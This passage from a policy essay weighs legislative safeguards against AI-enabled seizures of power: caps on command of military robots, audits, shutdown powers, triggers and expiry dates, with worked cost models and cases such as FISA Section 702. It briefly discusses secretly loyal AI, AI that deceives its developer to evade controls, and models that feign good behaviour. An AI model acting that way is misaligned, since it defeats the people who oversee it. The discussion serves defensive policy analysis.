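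Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to a House Democratic leadership post, wanted a vote before Congress's term ended in early January. Trump could veto the bill, but he said in April that there "should be" a kill switch, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026).

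### Limiting officeholders and empowering them

A limiting safeguard takes a power away from officeholders or makes them share it, while an empowering safeguard gives them a new power over other people. To tell them apart, a legislator can imagine the least trustworthy person with a real chance of winning office and ask what new things the rule would let that person do. A cap on how many military robots one person commands would give that person no new power, and neither would a requirement that Congress approve risky government uses of AI. A licensing office or a shutdown power would give that person considerable new power.

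Some safeguards can both protect democracy and be used against it. A compulsory audit restrains a company's executives, but whoever appoints the auditors can also use it to harass those executives. The effect depends on how the auditors are appointed. Likewise, constitutional courts in both Germany and Thailand can dissolve political parties, and the effect of that power depends on how the judges are appointed.

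Limits on these powers can also help a plotter. If a second official has to approve any domestic use of military robots, that official could block their use against an armed mob. On 6 January 2021, National Guard troops reached the US Capitol more than three hours after its police chief asked for them, partly because several Pentagon officials had to approve the deployment. A veto is still safer than a power to act alone, because its holder cannot use it to deploy robots. But a country that relies on vetoes needs some force that can defend parliament without waiting for approval.

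Limits on presidents do not stop a company executive who plots to seize power with a secretly loyal AI, so somebody in government needs the authority to intervene. Congress could have one institution request an intervention and another decide on it, as Germany does with party bans. American surveillance law has a version of this for emergencies, in which the attorney general can start a wiretap immediately but has to apply to the FISA court within seven days. A shutdown law on that model would let officials stop a dangerous AI system quickly but require them to show a judge their evidence within a week.

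Even that would fail if the president and the company were working together, because the president would never order the shutdown, much as Bavaria chose not to ban the Nazi party in 1922. The source of the 23% estimate rates such collusion as one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. Someone outside the executive, such as a congressional minority or a state attorney general, would need the right to bring the case to court.

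## How should the cost of acting too early be weighed against the cost of acting too late?

A power that a president might abuse can still be worth creating if it prevents something worse, so a legislature has to compare two possible mistakes. It acts too early if it adopts a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary or badly aimed, or that the incumbent uses against opponents, and too late if someone attempts a power grab before an effective safeguard exists.

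In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) treats blocking a technology that would have been harmless as a type-I error and letting a harmful one spread as a type-II error. In Kaivanto's model, regulators should intervene when the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology is much lower than that of wrongly allowing it, permit the technology when it is much higher, and wait and monitor in between. If the public doesn't trust the evidence at all, this middle range disappears, and each interest group demands either a ban or no restrictions, according to its own view of the costs.

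The balance between acting too early and acting too late depends heavily on which mistake tends to correct itself. Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* set out an influential framework for comparing the harm done by courts' errors in antitrust law. Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, summarise its premise that wrongly permitting a business practice does less damage than wrongly forbidding it, because markets tend to correct only the first mistake. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, replies that conservatives who use the framework overstate how common and how harmful wrongful bans are. For power grabs, Easterbrook's premise is probably backwards, because a parliament can repeal an unnecessary audit rule, but a ruler who has taken over the state can silence anyone who would correct the mistake.

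### A worked example

A simple model makes the comparison explicit. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone makes a serious attempt at an AI-enabled power grab, and a 40% chance that such an attempt succeeds permanently. Suppose also that a permanent seizure would do the country 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 units.

Early safeguards would cut the chance of success by 30%, from 40% to 28%, which saves 6 units. They cost 2 units to run. There is also a 1% chance that an incumbent abuses them and does 300 units of harm, which adds an expected cost of 3. The net gain is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 unit. As a formula:

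Net gain = p × s × r × L − c − q × H

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the net gain is zero |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance of a serious attempt | 5% | 4.2% |
| s: chance that it succeeds for good | 40% | 33% |
| r: cut in the chance of success | 30% | 25% |
| L: loss from a permanent seizure | 1,000 | 833 |
| c: running cost of the safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| q: chance that an incumbent abuses them | 1% | 1.3% |
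| H: harm from that abuse | 300 | 400 |

The gain disappears if the chance of an attempt is 4% instead of 5%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The chance of abuse is just as hard to estimate. Historians can list emergency powers that leaders abused, but such a list does not give a rate, and here the difference between 1% and 1.4% would decide the matter. With expected costs of 5 units and expected savings of 6, Kaivanto's model would probably favour waiting and monitoring, but that advice assumes that the people monitoring would survive a mistake.

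The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. Legislators have little control over whether anyone attempts a power grab, but they can make a safeguard harder to abuse. A limit on officeholders would also gain 1 unit if nobody could abuse it, even if it cut a power grab's chance of success by only 15%.

### What a first attempt teaches

This calculation leaves out the main benefit of reacting, which is learning. Suppose a country that survives one attempt has a 50% chance of facing another. Its legislators can use what they learned to write a rule that cuts an attempt's chance of success by 60%, still costs 2 units to run and is too narrow to abuse. With the original safeguards, the country could expect to lose 145 units, including 5 for running costs and possible abuse. With the better rule, it could expect to lose 82, so the lesson is worth 63 units to a country that has survived an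 attempt.

But a country can use the lesson only if the first attempt fails. Without early safeguards, the chance that a country faces an attempt and it fails is 3% (0.05 × 0.6), so the expected value of learning is just under 2 units. If AI raised the success rate to 90%, that chance would fall to 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1).

| Strategy | Expected cost up to the end of the first attempt | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
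|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt safeguards | 20 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| Wait, then write the better rule after a failed attempt | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Adopt safeguards early and never revise them | 19 | 5.2 | 24.2 |
| Adopt safeguards early and replace them after a failed attempt | 19 | 3.0 | 22.0 |

In this example, acting early is better than waiting only if the legislature can revise its first rule. Early safeguards also make the first attempted power grab more likely to fail (72% instead of 60%), which makes it more likely that the legislature can learn from it. Acting early with the option to revise beats waiting by half a unit, but other numbers could easily reverse that. The benefit of being able to revise is more reliable, since it requires only that the lesson improves the rule.

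Critics of AI regulation quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) want rules against existential threats "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". This assumes that the regulators will still be in place at that time.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists studying conservation worked out the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, concluded that if people will know more later, an irreversible step has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, a result called the irreversibility effect.

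The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the OECD's, that clearing it now yields 90 units in each of two periods, or 180 in total. If preserved, the forest yields nothing in the first period, but by the second, scientists will know whether its plants contain a valuable medicine. It is then equally likely to be worth 300 units or nothing. Preserving it forever is worth 150 on average, so clearing it now looks better.

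The government can also wait. If the scientists find the medicine, it keeps the forest and gains 300. If they don't, it clears the forest and gains 90. Waiting is worth 195 on average, or 15 more than clearing the forest immediately. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value.

A parliament that lets one person command a robot army might be unable to take the army back. If parliament refuses this year, it can still agree next year, when engineers may be better at finding hidden loyalties in the robots. An early limit on command is therefore worth somewhat more than the harm it is likely to prevent this year, because it also keeps the choice open.

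The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything in the meantime. There also has to be a real choice later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier management research that a later choice counts as an option only if someone has a credible right to make it, the possible loss is limited, and there will still be a meaningful decision to make. Suppose parliament let the president build the robot army on condition that it could review the decision in two years. Parliament's right to refuse would not be credible, because the army could stop it from meeting.

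It is also unclear how much the effect matters in practice. The OECD cites few estimates, and one study of Costa Rican forests found that the effect mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what forests are worth.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Using a technology sometimes teaches people more than waiting does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Much of what people know about AI, however, comes from using it. Gans (2024) shows that if regulators discover harms through real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better, especially when it is reversible.

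For similar reasons, Kaivanto favours supervised trials of limited length and scale, called regulatory sandboxes. But he doubts that they suit general-purpose AI, because nobody can credibly estimate how much harm a mistake would do in a system with so many uses. They would suit a robot army loyal to one person even less, since the effects of a single failed trial might be permanent.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company learns about dangers by scaling up, which may make them permanent, and can also learn about them by waiting, which delays the benefits. It may ignore some of the harm to other people and may know more than its regulator.

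One paper proves that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps the technology's growth in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Under the paper's conditions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A parliament could apply the idea by allowing the army 200 robots and raising the number after each round of tests.

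Their proof assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society. A head of government who set the cap and was plotting a power grab could raise it. A cap also fixes only one outcome. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) observes, a ceiling on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, and a limit on delay leaves the risk uncertain.

### Safeguards that are hard to undo

The irreversibility effect can also be a reason to delay a safeguard. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, identifies two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early, but a power company can't recover the money it spends on filters if the pollution proves harmless, so there is also a reason to wait.

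In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, a government can pay an unrecoverable cost to end emissions, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm reaches a certain threshold. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. The multiplier is 1.5 if γ is 3, and 2 if γ is 2. But the government in this model can always adopt the policy later, and a successful power grab would remove that option.

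Politics can make a policy hard to undo even when it costs little. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often favour waiting more strongly than permanent damage favours acting. Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office is an example of political inflexibility, since abolishing it required a two-thirds majority.

Other models give different answers because they make different assumptions. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's finding that faster learning justifies deeper early cuts in emissions when a policy has no sunk costs, but that uncertainty has an ambiguous effect when there are sunk costs. Saphores and Carr find that the two kinds of irreversibility compete when environmental uncertainty is small, but recommend cutting emissions immediately when it is large enough. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving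 and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favours waiting if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and early action if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. AI-enabled power grabs may be closer to the situation that favours early action, since AI is improving quickly and a careful plotter would give little warning.

The worked example changes sharply if the abuse of a safeguard could be permanent. Suppose an incumbent could use a power to shut down AI companies to stay in office for good. That abuse would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 300, so its expected harm would rise from 3 to 10 units and the safeguards would produce a net loss of 6. The irreversibility effect is a reason to hold back from creating a power like that, but a reason to adopt a cap on how many military robots one person commands, because a legislature can raise the cap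 at any time.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Because the model multiplies probabilities by losses, a large enough loss can offset any low probability. With a one-in-a-million chance of an attempt, the safeguards would still break even if the loss from permanent tyranny were about 42 million units. Someone who counted the freedom of every future generation could easily estimate a loss that large.

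Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little the victim believes him, he can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, advises AI policymakers to avoid this trap. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same objection in their comparison with Pascal's wager.

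The objection is weaker if the probability is not tiny. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, those who assessed power centralisation gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations added no new precautions, and an 11% chance if they made pragmatic efforts.

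These figures can't simply replace the 5% in the worked example, because the category includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and financial losses of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments, which used a stricter definition of catastrophe, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

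Some safeguards against a permanent seizure of power could themselves enable one, so the size of the loss cannot justify every safeguard. In the worked example, the safeguards lower the chance of a permanent seizure from 2% to 1.4%. If they also created a 1% chance that an incumbent would use them to seize power permanently, the total risk would rise to about 2.4%, and a legislator should reject them however terrible tyranny would be. When the stakes are enormous, running costs hardly matter, and the best choice is the one with the lowest total chance of permanent tyranny. This standard counts against many of the sweeping powers that critics fear.

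Another way to stop the mugger is to ignore very small chances. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. Any such limit is arbitrary, and its effect depends on how people divide up a risk. A danger with a 1-in-20,000 chance each year is below Buffon's limit, but its chance over a century is about 1 in 200.

Supporters of early safeguards don't need to assume an astronomical loss. The safeguards in the worked example are worthwhile if the loss from a permanent seizure exceeds 833 units, which is less than three times the assumed harm from abusing them. Someone who distrusts huge numbers can cap the loss and see which safeguards are still worthwhile.

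### Safeguards that pay without the threat

A no-regret measure is worth its cost even if no one would ever have attempted a power grab. The test for one sets the chance of an attempt to zero and counts only the measure's everyday benefits. The measure passes if these at least equal its running cost plus the expected harm from abuse. The safeguards in the worked example have no everyday benefits, so they fail by 5 units.

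Measures that fail the comparison can still be ranked by how likely an attempted power grab would have to be to justify them. The safeguards in the worked example would be justified if the chance of an attempt were at least 4.2%. If they also brought 3 units of everyday benefit, that threshold would fall to 1.7%.

The following ranking is a rough judgement, based mostly on experience outside AI.

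| Measure | Everyday benefit | Main cost or danger | Does it pay without the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes fraud and unsafe products | False reports and leaked secrets | Very probably |
| Logs of government AI use | Help people challenge wrong decisions | Storage, and surveillance of officials | Probably, if an independent body holds a copy |
| Several suppliers | A backup, and more bargaining power | Duplicate systems to buy and secure | Often for critical systems, less often for small ones |
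| Audits for hidden loyalties | May find sabotage or other concealed flaws | Scarce experts and access to secrets | Uncertain |
| A cap on one person's military robots | Limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password | Slower response to an attack | Uncertain |
| A power to shut down AI systems | Could stop a dangerous malfunction | Abuse by the incumbent | Only if serious malfunctions are likely enough |

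Whistleblower protection has the best record, and it is useful even if no one attempts a power grab. The False Claims Act, for example, rewards people who report fraud against the US government. In fiscal year 2024 the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the act, including more than $2.4 billion from lawsuits brought by whistleblowers.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows why logs are useful in ordinary times. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases involving a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office denied for years that the supplier's staff could change branch accounts remotely, but a High Court judge found in 2019 that they could. Complete logs, open to an independent expert, might have settled the question much sooner. Logs could also expose a plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that because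 governments lack oversight of AI used inside companies, people planning a coup can more easily keep it secret. A logging rule that covered only ministries would therefore miss an important route to a coup.

The case for several suppliers is more mixed. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A backup from another company can be very valuable during such a failure, but it costs money even when nothing fails. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for its F-35 fighter after arguing that the savings from competition were too uncertain to justify spending nearly $3 billion more. An agency with one small AI system might reasonably decide that a second supplier isn't worth the money either.

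Each of these measures has some downside. A leader could search the logs for officials who refused an order, or use an anonymous reporting channel to collect accusations against disloyal staff. Each extra supplier with access to secret systems gives spies another target. Even a measure that benefits the country can be unwelcome to the people who have to adopt it. A minister, for example, gains little from a permanent record of the ministry's mistakes.

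No-regret measures alone would not be enough. Suppose whistleblower protection, logs and several suppliers each removed a tenth of a power grab's remaining chance of success. Together, they would lower that chance from 40% to about 29%, and the expected loss from 20 units to 14.6. A cap on command would do more against a robot army, but it ranks lower because its everyday benefits are less certain. A legislature that adopted only no-regret measures would be better protected against fraud and faulty software, but it would still depend on human soldiers to refuse an illegal order.

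## Can triggers, expiry dates and scheduled reviews replace the choice between early and late?

A legislature that finds a cap on military robots too burdensome today could still vote for one that takes effect when robots can do a soldier's job. Such a rule has a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that brings it into force. Legislators can also give a power an expiry date, so that it ends unless they renew it, or require a review of a law after a set time. All three let people agree on a rule while they disagree about the danger. Their record is mixed, largely because the people they were meant to restrain have often controlled the trigger, the renewal or the review.

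### Triggers

AI companies began to publish rules with triggers in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, described it in general terms in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model gains a specified dangerous capability, the developer will hold it back until specified protections are in place. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to coach a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then has to stop users from getting such help and secure the model well enough that terrorists are unlikely to steal it.

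People who disagree about AI can accept the same promise to act if a set condition is met. Those who expect the danger soon can expect protections soon, while those who think it will never come can expect to fund little more than tests. The condition can be a demonstrated harm as well as a new capability. Transformer describes a proposal by prominent researchers for a blueprint that would match policies to possible developments of both kinds in advance.

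Evaluators can't run the most informative test of Karnofsky's example, which would have novices try to build a real weapon, so they set easier tasks. A model that fails these tasks is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin and starting the protections when the capability seems near.

The margin between the trigger and the dangerous level may have to be large. If an AI ability doubles every four months and a country needs 18 months to hire and train auditors, the ability will double four and a half times before the auditors are ready. The trigger then has to go off when the ability is less than a twentieth of the dangerous level, and setting it that low is not very different from starting now.

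### Who decides that the condition holds

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development or deployment if its protections fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had foreseen this pressure and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for cases where a developer without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for a company that fears losing to a reckless rival, but it lifts the commitment in a close race, when the company has most reason to cut corners. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that these clauses relax a company's duties without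 improving anyone's response to the danger.

OpenAI's thresholds had more effect. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

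The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI had defined it, decided when Astra reached it and judged its own safeguards good enough. OpenAI had also changed the consequences of reaching a threshold. Its first rules, published in December 2023, barred it from further developing a model still rated Critical after safeguards and from releasing one still rated High. A 2025 revision let work on a Critical model continue if the company considered its safeguards sufficient. The restrictions on Astra also apply mainly to outsiders, so they would do little to stop an executive who wanted to misuse it.

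*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or feigns good behaviour. It argues that companies should pause because models have since met or nearly met all of them. But nobody made those commitments in 2020, and it is easy to choose conditions that events have already met. The post is better evidence that people get used to things that once alarmed them, which is a reason to write triggers down early.

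### Triggers that miss the event

Even an honest judge can overlook a danger if the rule describes it badly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on AI law and on practice in fields such as public health and finance to set eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applies them to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and two for a lower-level alert. The criteria ruled out the other three: an alleged ricin plot, a failure to pass on a credible public safety warning, and the use of AI in military targeting. The military case was ruled out at the second step because the criteria follow existing laws that exclude military AI.

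The researchers trace such blind spots to four features of current rules, all of which would matter in a power grab.

| Feature of the rules | What it could miss in a power grab |
|---|---|
| Most reporting duties begin only after harm | A secret loyalty that auditors find before anyone uses it |
| Officials assess incidents one at a time | Thousands of politically chosen tax audits, each of which looks like an error |
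| Thresholds are too vague to test, or very high | A plot that has injured nobody, under a Californian threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Rules assume an event with a beginning and an end | A takeover through many small legal changes |

One trigger in California's law applies before any harm occurs. It covers AI that deceives its developer to get around controls. But if the head of the company had the AI made secretly loyal to them, it would be deceiving everyone except that person, so it might not count as deceiving its developer.

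Gomez and colleagues recommend two remedies from other fields. The World Health Organization requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox, whatever harm it has done so far. Banks watch their fraud losses and act when these rise above a set level. A parliament could similarly order an inquiry whenever the share of audits aimed at opposition donors rose sharply. We can't tell from the study how often real triggers would fail, because the same researchers designed the criteria, chose the ten cases and judged the results. The study also tested whether incidents needed international coordination, not whether a government was abusing its power at home.

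### Powers that expire

A trigger starts a rule and an expiry date ends it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, including Section 215, which the government was using to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk.

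The deadline became useful in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the collection and an appeals court ruled against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions* says that the provisions lapsed for a day before Congress passed the law that restricted them. They expired again in March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but the two chambers did not agree on a bill in time, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Agencies could still use the provisions for investigations that had begun before the deadline.

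Section 702 of FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, has a longer record. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. It grew out of a law that Congress passed in August 2007 to last only 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal has set a new expiry date and that Congress has mostly used renewals to amend the section. Some amendments have restricted surveillance and others have expanded it. In 2024 Congress tightened oversight of FBI searches involving politicians and journalists, but it also let agencies collect information on drug trafficking and demand help from more kinds of company.

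In April 2026 Republican defections in the House defeated both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. Congress extended the section to 30 April, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and then for another 45 days. CyberScoop called such delays a "perennial ritual". Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to oversee the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democrats refused to extend the power while Pulte held the post. The House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section lapsed on 12 June for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

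An expiry date let legislators withhold a surveillance power from an official they distrusted, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay valid until they run out. The FISA court had approved another year of collection on 17 March, so agencies could continue collecting for nine months after the law expired. Two Republican committee chairs also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the lost authority.

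Congress also lacked evidence it needed for the next decision. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* says the court's March ruling reportedly objected to FBI search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. The law gave the administration until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but by 27 October it had published neither. Trump said he would oppose renewal unless Congress passed his elections bill with it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before January, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insisted on major reforms first.

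The lapse removed a protection along with the power, because Congress had given both the same expiry date. The repeal covered the whole surrounding chapter of FISA, including sections that required agencies to get a court order before targeting Americans abroad. For collection overseas, the main remaining protection is an older rule requiring the attorney general's approval, which is in an executive order that a president can rewrite.

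### Powers that renew themselves

An expiry date is much weaker if the person who holds the power can also renew it. After Watergate, a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, one of them from 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and made later emergencies expire after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing them.

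Presidents have routinely renewed national emergencies. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iranian government property in November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its latest renewal as November 2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, though other counts differ by a few. Many are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress supports, so the number alone does not show abuse. But no law defines an emergency, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out, so the president decides when the power begins and whether it continues.

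Since the *Chadha* ruling, Congress has also been unable to end an emergency without risking a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

### Scheduled reviews

A compulsory review is even weaker, because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers find, and sometimes nobody holds the review. The National Emergencies Act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for more than 40 years neither did.

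The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines scheduled reviews with staggered starting dates. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI. The high-risk list includes many systems for policing, courts and public benefits, though the Act does not cover military or national security uses. Developers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the systems, both of which could help guard against abuses of power. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

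In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties because the technical standards were late. Under its proposed trigger, the duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if it never did. The law that passed uses fixed dates instead. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, and moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

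The delay had a practical reason, since companies struggle to follow rules without standards. But European legislators changed the timetable before anyone had to comply, so they had no evidence of whether the duties worked. The bans in the same Act had applied since February 2025, and the amending law kept them and added two more. One case proves little, but it suggests that opponents can more easily postpone a rule that has not taken effect. A trigger deliberately creates a period when a rule has been enacted but does not yet apply, so it gives opponents the same opportunity.

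### A worked design

This record suggests that if parliament does nothing, limits on officeholders should stay in force and new powers should lapse. A parliament could apply this rule to the army's robots and to AI systems that cause an emergency.

| | Cap on the robots one person commands | Audits for secret loyalties, and a second official's approval for domestic use | Power to shut down an AI system |
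|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Immediately | When a panel finds that robots can do a soldier's job | When the panel confirms an emergency, though a minister may act alone for seven days |
| When it ends | When two-thirds of parliament vote to repeal it | When two-thirds of parliament vote to repeal it | After 30 days for each order, and after two years for the power itself |
| If nobody acts | It stays | It starts after three years anyway | It lapses |

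The governing parties choose two of the panel's five members, the opposition chooses two, and senior judges choose one. The government cannot dismiss the members, who can inspect the army's and the manufacturers' tests and publish a finding every six months. These rules matter because a government body might not be independent. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let national AI safety institutes judge when AI is too close to escaping control, but in 2026 the White House removed the head of the American institute after four days.

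Any two of the five members can start the audits and approvals, but four must agree that an emergency exists. A president would therefore need to control four members to stop a limit from starting or to be sure of prolonging a shutdown.

The different thresholds also reflect how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of recognising that robots have reached the set level, and a 10% chance of wrongly thinking so. If the members judge independently, a panel using a two-vote rule has a 91% chance of catching the change at a given review, compared with 68% under a simple majority. The chance of a false alarm is also higher, at 8% compared with 1%, but a false alarm only makes the audits start early. Emergencies should be easier to recognise. If each member has a 90% chance of recognising a real one and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one, a panel using the four-vote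 rule would confirm 92% of real emergencies and approve a false one less than once in 2,000 times. A real panel would be less reliable, because its members would see much of the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes.

The defaults matter over a longer period. If parliament had to renew the cap every year and each vote had a 90% chance of passing, the cap would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The shutdown power is deliberately subject to that uncertainty. To avoid the problems with Section 702, parliament has to renew the power in a vote on nothing else, and any order must end within 30 days of the power lapsing. The cap and the audits are in a different law, so they stay in force if the power lapses.

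Mengesha suggests binding the companies too, by having them file plans with a public registry that state what they would do when a given condition arose. A company that didn't follow its plan would lose a deposit. That could discourage an ordinary company from ignoring a trigger, but it would not deter a plotter who expected to control the courts.

Parliament still has to act early: it must create the panel, guarantee its access and pass the cap before anyone knows whether a president will misuse robots. The trigger postpones only the more burdensome limits, and for no more than three years. If the president's party held two-thirds of the seats, as Viktor Orbán's did, it could repeal all of these measures. The cap could also prove too low during a foreign attack, and a third of the members could block an increase.
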